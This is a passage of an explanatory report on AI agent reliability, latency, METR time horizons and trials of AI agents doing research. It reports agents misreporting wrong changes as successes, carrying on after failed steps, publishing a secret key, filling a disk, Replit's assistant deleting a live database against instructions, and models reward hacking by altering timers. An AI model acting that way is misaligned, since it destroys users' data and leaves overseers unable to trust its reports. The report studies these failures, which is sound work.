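The motors receive 50 targets a second in this example, but the robot reacts to its surroundings much more slowly. If a cup moves just after the camera takes a picture, the robot keeps reaching for the old position for up to 0.7 seconds, because the next picture comes half a second later and the new chunk another 200 ms after that. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between how often a robot receives commands and how often it takes account of new observations. Longer chunks increase only how often it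 receives commands.

*When to Switch* (2026), published in October, shows the benefit of keeping enough movements in reserve, using a real robot that ran at 30 commands a second. In one set-up, each call to the model took 271 ms, which was 37 ms longer than the remaining movements would last, so the robot had to pause. In another, the model was slower, at 372 ms a call, but the reserve lasted 700 ms longer than the call, so the robot could keep moving. The smoother motion came from committing to older plans, which is a poor trade-off if people are walking around the robot.

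Other researchers address the delay itself. *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts what the robot's situation will be when the new chunk begins, so that the model doesn't plan from an outdated picture. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) describes an earlier system that ran a large robot model at 30 predictions a second on a single consumer graphics card. Cameras and networks add further delays, so a robot using such a model would react somewhat more slowly than that figure suggests.

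### Real surroundings and work that waits

Success in RealtimeBench wouldn't mean a model could handle the physical world. The harness gives the model exact positions and sometimes calculates how soon it will hit an obstacle. A household robot has to work these things out from imperfect camera images, and its mistakes can break things. Gym-Anything-RT does require the model to interpret images itself, but its games still have clean graphics, fixed rules and a restart button.

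Poor scores on these tests are also less serious than they look, because many valuable tasks, such as proving a theorem or fixing a faulty program, do not change while a model works on them.

For dangerous capabilities, a model's speed matters relative to that of the people or systems opposing it. A model that takes nineteen seconds to respond is too slow to control a falling Tetris piece, but it is quick compared with a security analyst who has to read an alert, find a colleague and decide whether to shut down a server. Slow responses are therefore a serious obstacle to steering a vehicle through traffic but a much smaller one in cyber operations, where machines are usually faster than people.

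## Repeated trials in complex environments

Most office work doesn't need an immediate answer, so a slow agent can do it. But people who delegate work want it done right every time, and an average score doesn't show whether an agent will do that. Researchers have therefore begun to run each task many times and count how many tasks an agent gets right on every attempt.

### What an average hides

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p each time it tries, and its attempts are independent, which means that one result tells you nothing about the next. For k attempts,

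chance that all succeed = pᵏ

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent succeeds on each independent trial with probability p = 0.9, it has a 43% chance of succeeding on all k = 8 trials. It is almost certain to succeed at least once, because the chance of eight failures in a row is one in 100 million. The agent would be a poor choice for a payroll office that needs eight correct payments, but its failures would matter little to a programmer who wants one working solution and can test all eight.

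Real attempts are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder than others. If an agent averages 90% on 100 tasks because it always succeeds on 90 and always fails on the other ten, it completes 90% of them on all eight attempts and also 90% on at least one. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on each of the rest, it still averages 90% but completes only about 58% on all eight. The more the failures concentrate on the same tasks, the closer the share completed every time and the share completed at least once come to the average. Retrying then helps less, but users can learn which tasks not to give the agent.

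*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing, falls between these extremes. The table compares its results over eight attempts with the results the formulas predict if the attempts are independent.

| Model | One attempt | All eight, if independent | All eight, measured | At least one, if independent | At least one, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 5% | 44% | over 99% | 87% |
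| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 4% | 31% | over 99% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 0.1% | 18% | 99% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 0.1% | 13% | 99% | 76% |

Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts at a task almost nine times as often as it would have if the attempts were independent, so many of its failures must fall on the same tasks. Sol and Astra have the same average pass rate, but there are more tasks that Astra passes at least once and fewer that it passes every time.

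A steady overall score doesn't guarantee that a model will reliably complete a particular task. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which gives agents engineering work in unfamiliar code, Fable 5.1's total score varied by only 0.4 points from run to run, the least of any model. Yet its results on individual tasks varied the most, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others in the total.

### Four dimensions of reliability

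Consistency is only part of what engineers mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, first released in February, took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether it copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rewords the request.
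- Predictability is whether its stated confidence reveals when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety is how often it breaks the rules it works under, and how much harm results.

They divide these into twelve metrics. To measure outcome consistency, they run each task several times, calculate the share of successful runs, p̂, and average (2p̂ − 1)² across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An airline's agent that approves the same refund request in three of five runs scores 0.04.

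Trajectory consistency compares the steps an agent took in different runs. One version checks whether the agent used the same mix of actions in each run. The other counts the changes needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, as a share of the longer sequence. An agent that reads a file, edits it and runs a test, but next time edits before reading, scores 1 on the mix and 0.33 on the order, because two of the three steps differ. Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of tool calls vary between runs, since this variation can make an agent hard to budget for even if it gives the right answer every time.

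The conference version of the paper covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web research and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. The other 24 airline tasks contained errors. Each model did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail and asked the models how confident they were.

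Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence came closer to their success rate. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did markedly worse when the same request was reworded. Models chose similar kinds of action from run to run but performed them in a different order.

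Princeton's *Agent*, a results page for GPT-5.5, shows how much the model's scores depend on the benchmark. The model has an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on another. Its overall reliability is 0.79 on the first and 0.89 on the second. That score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness is close to its maximum on both benchmarks, which raises the average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the score because averaging would hide rare disasters.

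Part of the lag behind accuracy comes from how outcome consistency is scored. A task that a model never solves scores 1. If a better model solves it in two runs out of five, the score falls to 0.04, and only solving it every time brings the score back to 1. Consistency can therefore drop while a model is getting better, though an agent that has just begun to solve a task is still risky to leave unsupervised on it. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks, probably because they failed those tasks every time, and that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones.

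The finding is also less settled than the paper's title might suggest. *New Paper*, a summary of the February version by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, put outcome consistency at between 30% and 75%, but readers later found a mistake in how an early preprint calculated it, so that range is unsafe to rely on. The three don't expect reliability to keep rising in a straight line, which would make it perfect in about three years, because they think each tenfold cut in failures will be as hard as the one before. For high-stakes unattended work, they want a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. Even at 99.9%, an agent whose failures are independent has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 jobs without a failure.

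### Repeated trials with later models

Several benchmarks have since repeated their tasks with newer models, and *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports the most encouraging results. It tested 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks in which an agent works through a chain of requests to other software. The frontier models' success rate fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when they had to succeed all five times, while GPT-5.4 mini's fell by 26.3 points. Even the weakest model completed 85% of the tasks at least once in five attempts.

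Other studies found larger drops. On the 555 business tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 83.3% but succeeded in all three runs on 73.5% of tasks. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly lower average but succeeded in all three runs on slightly more tasks, 75.1%. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests programming inside a game engine, the success rate was about 31 percentage points lower when all five attempts had to succeed than when one success in five was enough.

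*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough repeated trials. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 office and customer-service tasks, and each model attempted every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.5% and succeeded on all 20 attempts at 241 tasks (47.5%). Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, averaged 51.7%. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

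A model's consistency can differ between kinds of task. Astra was less consistent than Opus 5.5 at auditing, but in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* it earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, against nine for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for Astra. Estimates of consistency can also be unstable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes two rounds of repeated runs with the same Claude Sonnet configuration. Results varied between attempts on 25% of 87 tasks in one round, and on 46% of tasks in the other, which used 50 of those 87.

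These benchmarks use different tasks and different numbers of attempts, and passing 20 times is much harder than passing three, so they can't show whether reliability has caught up with accuracy since the Princeton study. On these benchmarks, frontier models have become very consistent at some structured work but remain erratic at auditing, engineering and customer service.

### What makes an environment hard

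*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must follow a guide, use an old reimbursement website, recover the employee's details from an earlier report, and find the right amount among receipts, emails and bank records. A new email changes the claim midway, and the agent can settle one inconsistency only by asking the user.

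At launch, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The two scores can differ this much because each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. By the first formula, an agent that met each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time, independently, would meet all of them only 25% of the time. The completion rate was also lower on longer tasks.

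The 89.3% that Anthropic reports for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from a later version, OSWorld 2.1, so it doesn't show that full completion has more than quadrupled. Any later score that gives credit for unfinished tasks should be compared with the 54.8%, and the agents being compared should have the same tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, lets its agent run typed commands as well as click, whereas agents in the main official results typically rely on clicking and typing in the visible interface.

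About 65% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks require two or more applications or web services. Agents were generally good at operating each one. They had more trouble with information missing from the instructions, such as a detail in an old record, with tracking many items, and with reconciling conflicting sources. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing their own mistakes.

Ten tasks change while the agent is working, usually because a message arrives. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both had partial scores of about 45% on these. Six tasks require the agent to ask the user something, but agents often guessed instead. Opus 4.7 scored 52% on these six and GPT-5.5 scored 43%, though six tasks are too few to rank the models on this.

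Some steps can't be undone. In one task, an agent published a secret access key when it uploaded a software project. In another, it noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of storage left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk.

Thinkingbox-Bench tests AI agents on retail, travel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee who reveals some facts only when asked. The agent must also follow a written policy of up to 3,684 words. A program then checks whether the agent made the required changes to the records and no changes it shouldn't have made. Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of its retail attempts but only 50% of its booking attempts. The number of steps doesn't fully explain such gaps. Insurance tasks need about as many actions as retail tasks, yet 14 models averaged 33%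 on insurance and 59% on retail. Li and colleagues suggest that models may know standard shopping procedures better.

In about 80% of failures, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or a search that found nothing. Sometimes it carried on as though the step had worked. In another 10%, it completed a wrong change, such as editing somebody else's record, and might still report success.

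This evidence is of little use for judging how well an agent works alongside people and other agents. Thinkingbox's simulated users cooperate and never change their aims, and only the tested agent can alter the records. A real colleague may edit the same booking while the agent is working on it or contradict yesterday's request, so results from real workplaces would probably be worse.

### Whether agents lack places to practise

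On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asks why computer use has improved more slowly than programming, even though software can easily check whether an order went through. He argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can repeat it thousands of times, cheaply and from an identical starting point. Programming tasks meet this condition, but an online shop would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same purchase. Developers can build replicas of such sites, but Patel says this still takes a lot of human labour. He also attributes the slower progress to pretraining data containing less good visual material and to video quickly filling the context window.

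The making of *OSWorld 2.0* supports his account of the obstacles. Its developers hosted 31 websites themselves because live ones change their layouts, block automated visitors and can't return to an earlier state. People designed about 90% of the tasks. Tasks proposed by a language model often had unrealistic files or loopholes that would let an agent score without doing the work.

Li and colleagues come closer to testing the argument, because their sandbox resets to the same starting point before every attempt. Reinforcement learning in this sandbox raised Qwen3.8-27B's average from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. A small model can evidently improve a lot at office work when it has an environment to practise in. However, the model was tested in the same kind of environment it was trained in, and a higher average doesn't necessarily mean a more consistent agent.

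Easy access to practice isn't enough, though. Programming is the field where developers can most easily repeat tasks, yet the strongest model in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* earned full credit on only 26.6% of its runs. The OSWorld 2.0 failures also seem to come more from losing track of a long job than from unfamiliarity with websites. The same generation of agents scored 79% to 83% on the original OSWorld, which has much shorter tasks. Practice on replicas might also teach agents to keep track of long jobs, but nobody has shown this with an experiment that puts equal training effort into two similar kinds of work and makes only one of them repeatable.

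Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can build accurate replicas by itself, so rapid progress there would fit his argument. It would not settle his wider doubt about work that nobody can replay, such as winning a court case.

### Making a dependable system from an unreliable agent

A common reply is that an agent doesn't have to be reliable if the system around it is. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time and its attempts are independent. If a program can recognise a correct result and the agent may try five times, the system succeeds about 99% of the time. Software developers already let agents try again until the tests pass, and attackers can do the same if failed attempts have no consequences for them.

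The calculation is wrong if the attempts fail for the same reason. On auditing tasks, a second attempt raised the share that Opus 5.5 had passed at least once from 69% to 79%, but the fifth to eighth attempts together added only three percentage points. An agent that has misunderstood a policy will probably misunderstand it again. Attempts can also be expensive. One run of Opus 4.8 on an OSWorld 2.0 task cost about $72, so five would cost about $360 for work that takes a person less than two hours.

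It also needs a good check. Let f be the chance that the check accepts a wrong result, and assume that it accepts every correct one. If the agent keeps trying until something passes,

share of accepted results that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.6 and f = 0.1, about 94% of the accepted results are correct, and allowing more attempts doesn't raise that share. Retrying with a weak check is most misleading on the jobs the agent does worst. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, 53% of the accepted results are correct, and if it can't do the job at all, none are.

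Checks for office work are hard to build because failures can look like successes. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. Their check works because they know in advance what the records should contain, which a business usually doesn't. The agent's confidence is a poor substitute for such a check. On τ-bench, accepting only a model's most confident answers barely improved accuracy for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit.

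Retries don't work when an attempt changes something permanently. *APIFlow-Bench* acknowledges this limit of its own best-of-five scores, since an agent connected to live services can't take back a payment and try again. A company can sometimes avoid the problem by letting the agent work on a copy, or by holding payments and deletions until someone approves them. These safeguards have to be outside the agent's control. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

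Human review has helped coding assistants spread, because a programmer can reject a bad suggestion before it does harm. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. Review works best when checking takes much less time than doing the job. An agent that handles an expense claim saves little time if the reviewer has to reopen every receipt and bank record, and a reviewer who reads only the agent's final message will miss a wrong change that the agent reported as a success.

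## How success falls as tasks get longer

An agent that fails one step in twenty can usually finish a short task but will probably fail a long one. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, proposed a measure of this effect called the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025). It is the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. The paper measures length by the time a skilled person needs, so very different tasks can be compared on one scale.

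A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon also doesn't cover everything a person could do in two hours, because nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

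### How METR measures a horizon

METR first collects tasks of very different lengths. The original set had 170, of which 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds and seven take at least eight hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) describes a question about programming language syntax that takes a few seconds, a tool for testing trading strategies that takes about eight hours to speed up, and control software for a four-wheeled robot that takes about 30 hours to repair. Each task has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

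METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

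Next, METR's staff choose a harness for the model and fix any spurious failures on a small practice set. They run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, with a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers check the runs for cheating by the model. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. An equivalent formula is

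p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and b sets how steeply success falls. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two changes the curve's exponent as much as going from one hour to two. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (t/h)ᵇ equals a quarter. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

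In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a graph with a 50% success threshold does not address reliability at all, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since those at 50% and 80% do. That is plausible, but employers still wouldn't know how long the 99% horizon is today.

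### A constant chance of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for why longer tasks are harder. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves over a fixed length, just as a radioactive substance halves over its half-life:

p = (1/2)^(t/h)

The half-life h is also the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length t at which (1/2)^(t/h) equals 0.8, which gives t/h = log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 0.32. An agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes should therefore have an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 80% becomes 64%.

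METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step.

Ord's model fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates of its time horizon as 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Ord's model predicts 93 minutes at 80%, more than three times as long. It also overestimated the 80% horizons of earlier AI systems, but by less. According to METR values that the forum user tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had horizons of 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, while Ord's model predicts 44 minutes at 80%. OpenAI's o3 had horizons of 92 and 20 minutes, while Ord's model predicts 30 minutes at 80%.

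The table compares Ord's model with a logistic curve through Opus 4.5's two horizons, for which b is about 0.58.

| Human time | Success, constant failure rate | Success, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

The logistic curve is flatter, so Opus 4.5 does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than it would with a constant failure rate. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5's results show this directly. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute, nearly all of these tasks would have mixed results.

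A small change to Ord's model can reproduce both of Opus 4.5's horizons. If Opus 4.5 couldn't do 16% of the tasks, whatever their length, and had a half-life of about 386 minutes on the others, it would succeed 80% of the time at 27 minutes and 50% of the time at 289. Without the impossible tasks, the two horizons would be about 124 and 386 minutes, so these tasks cut the 80% horizon by nearly four fifths and the 50% horizon by only a quarter. This can't be the full explanation, because models rarely fail the shortest tasks.

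The shape of the curve may also be partly due to chance. METR estimates both horizons from one fitted curve, so a few unexpected failures on short tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon. Opus 4.5's estimate was especially noisy, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours for the 50% horizon. But the shortfall also appears in o3 and GPT-5, and there is some support from outside METR's tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated success on the company's own research tasks fell from 46% at two to four hours to 35% at four to eight hours, whereas a constant failure rate predicts a fall to about 21%.

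The difference determines whether retrying can make an agent dependable. If failures are random slips, a developer can divide a 289-minute job into ten equal parts and check each one. The agent would complete each part 93% of the time, and redoing the failed parts would add about 7% to the work. If the agent fails because it can't do one particular part, it will keep failing that part each time it tries.

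The choice of curve matters even more at high success rates. Starting from the same 289-minute horizon, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes for Opus 4.5, while the logistic curve implies about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, which is a good reason to take Marcus's complaint about missing data seriously.

### From two seconds to the limit of the tasks

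In Lee's account of METR's results, GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025. That is a 5,400-fold increase, or between 12 and 13 doublings, in six and a half years. METR originally estimated that the length doubled every seven months, but its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024.

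The 80% horizon has grown too, though less smoothly. Opus 4.5's 27 minutes was hardly better than GPT-5's 25, so progress on dependable work seemed to have stalled. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam gives four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, about nine times Opus 4.5's figure. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

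By then the best models were nearly too capable for the tests to measure. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), addresses this problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR added more open-ended work and tasks it expects to take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, although the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

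The horizons of newer models can also be estimated indirectly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and Naam reports a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubled with every five points on the index among the models METR had tested. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar calculation from Anthropic's internal index and estimated that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, about a working week. His estimate depends on the relationship still holding for models beyond the range METR tested, so it is much weaker evidence than running the models on week-long tasks.

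### Why long horizons are hard to pin down

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. If a model completes nearly everything, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to around 8 or 20 hours.

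Including more long tasks narrows the uncertainty in these estimates. When METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But people had done only five of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. METR also found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

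Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and three attempts cost at least $24,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to spend several weeks on a test, since some would have to leave their jobs to do it.

#### Counting runs in which the model cheats

A model sometimes finds a way to earn a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. If the task is to make a program faster, the model might alter the timer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score.

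How METR counts hacks can greatly affect a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a task six times, with three honest successes, two hacks and one ordinary failure. Its success rate is 83% if the hacks count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 75% if METR leaves them out. For the longest tasks, where one task can shift the horizon by hours, the same behaviour could produce very different estimates.

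None of the three choices is clearly right. Counting a hack as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may understate what the model could have done if it had attempted the task as intended. However the hack is scored, it is a failure for an employer, because the program is no faster.

#### Uncertain human times

METR treats the time humans take on each task as an exact number, although it often comes from only a few people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in late November. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals on the models' horizons by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of ten hours could be anywhere from about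 four to 23 hours.

Leaving out people's failed attempts also lowers METR's time horizons. If two people finish a task in four hours and a third gives up after ten, METR records about four hours, although the task would evidently take some professionals longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because overestimating every human time by a factor of two would double every horizon but leave the time between doublings the same. Only errors that differ between short and long tasks can change it.

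ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, one such error that the public data can't rule out. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and progress would be faster than it looks. Suppose a model's reported horizon is eight hours but should be 12. Starting from one minute, the horizon has doubled 9.5 times instead of 8.9, a difference of about 7%. Starting from two hours, it has doubled 2.6 times instead of 2, a difference of 29%. The long-run trend is therefore more reliable than any claim that progress has sped up in the last year.

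The reanalysis is a blog post, and AI wrote practically all of its code, so it needs checking. Its author has published the code, so others can check it. The reanalysis also tests only the human times and takes METR's tasks and scores as given.

### How far the tasks resemble real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Many of his objections concern the people METR timed. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original analysis used 286 successful attempts at 97 of the main tasks, about three per task. He is right that the sample is small and unrepresentative, but its main effect is to make the horizons uncertain, and the reanalysis suggests that the trend can hold even when they are quite uncertain.

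Witkin also points out that METR paid these people by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. But the bonuses he describes mostly remove this incentive. Someone paid $75 an hour would earn another $75 by stretching a typical four-hour task by an hour, while finishing successfully brought a bonus of $150, and finishing faster than everyone else brought $300 more. A person with no hope of being fastest might still have worked slowly.

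His point about public solutions is stronger. Most of METR's original tasks came from one collection, and METR acknowledges that about 34% of the tasks in that collection have solutions online, which models may have seen in training. Witkin traced 35 of METR's 46 families of related tasks and found that 11 had public solutions. Another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Memorised answers would make the chart overstate ability, and if newer models have memorised more of them than older ones, it would overstate progress too.

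His most important criticism is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR made much the same point in the original study, which lists five ways in which its tasks differ from real work:

- A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks are and how much judgment they require.
- The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone.
- It seldom has to make good use of a limited resource.
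- A single mistake rarely ruins the result.
- The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

The researchers turned these differences into 16 signs of "messiness" and scored every task that takes at least a minute. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. It is a better guide to everyday work than the overall curve, but it only covers models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have repeatedly beaten their success rates on the cleaner tasks.

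METR adds that most real work depends on knowledge the test leaves out. An engineer who has maintained a program for years may fix a fault in 20 minutes that would take a capable engineer new to the program two hours. METR therefore compares its human times to those of a new employee or an outside contractor. Automatic tests can also miss problems such as code that is too badly organised for anyone else to maintain, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on those tests.

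These objections cast more doubt on the lengths of the horizons than on the trend. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, but with very different horizons and often with weaker data. If messy work shortened every horizon by a factor of ten, agents would reach a given task length on messy work 3.3 doublings later than on METR's tasks, or about 13 months later at four months per doubling. The delay would be longer if the gap were growing, as Naam argues it is, based on OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work.

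## Controlled trials of AI doing research

Research usually has six stages, though researchers often return to an earlier one:

- choosing a question
- designing an experiment that could answer it
- building the experiment
- running it
- interpreting the results
- writing them up

A researcher might ask whether training a chatbot on users' ratings makes it flatter people more. She could design an experiment that compares two copies of one model, only one of which learns from ratings. To build the experiment, she has to write the training code and collect test questions, and to run it, she has to keep the computers working until both copies are ready. If the copy trained on ratings agrees with users more often, she has to decide whether it is flattering them or whether users tend to be right. Then she writes a paper that lets other people check her reasoning.

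In trials, AI agents build and run experiments well. Their results at other stages of research vary, and they do much better when a computer can score the outcome. Early tests hardly covered those other stages. METR's RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems, and OpenAI's PaperBench measures how well agents reproduce published papers. In both, people had already chosen the question and decided what counted as success.

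### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left almost everything except the question to the agent. Their method, shadow evaluation, gives an agent the central question of a paper that isn't yet public, so the agent can't look up the answer. The agent writes its own paper, and the original authors, who have spent months on the same problem, review it as they would a conference submission.

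Ordinary peer review is a weaker test than a controlled trial. AI-written papers have passed it, but a developer can submit many and announce only the ones that are accepted. The reviews are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the personas a language model can adopt and how far a developer can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving data unlike its training data, as might happen if a hospital began treating much older patients. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, graphics processors for experiments and full access to the web. It could also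 delegate work to other agents and ask AI reviewers for criticism.

The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. The researchers repaired a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did not help with the research. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

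The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The problems began at the design stage. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after testing them on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and decided to write a paper about why the problem couldn't be solved.

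That decision led to a serious misinterpretation. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the papers hard to read, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected without review.

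The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the reviewer built into the harness never recommended acceptance. A person who got the same verdict every round might have started again with better data, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the papers look better.

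### How much two rejections can prove

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds half the time would still fail both questions 25% of the time, and one that succeeds three-quarters of the time would fail both about 6% of the time.

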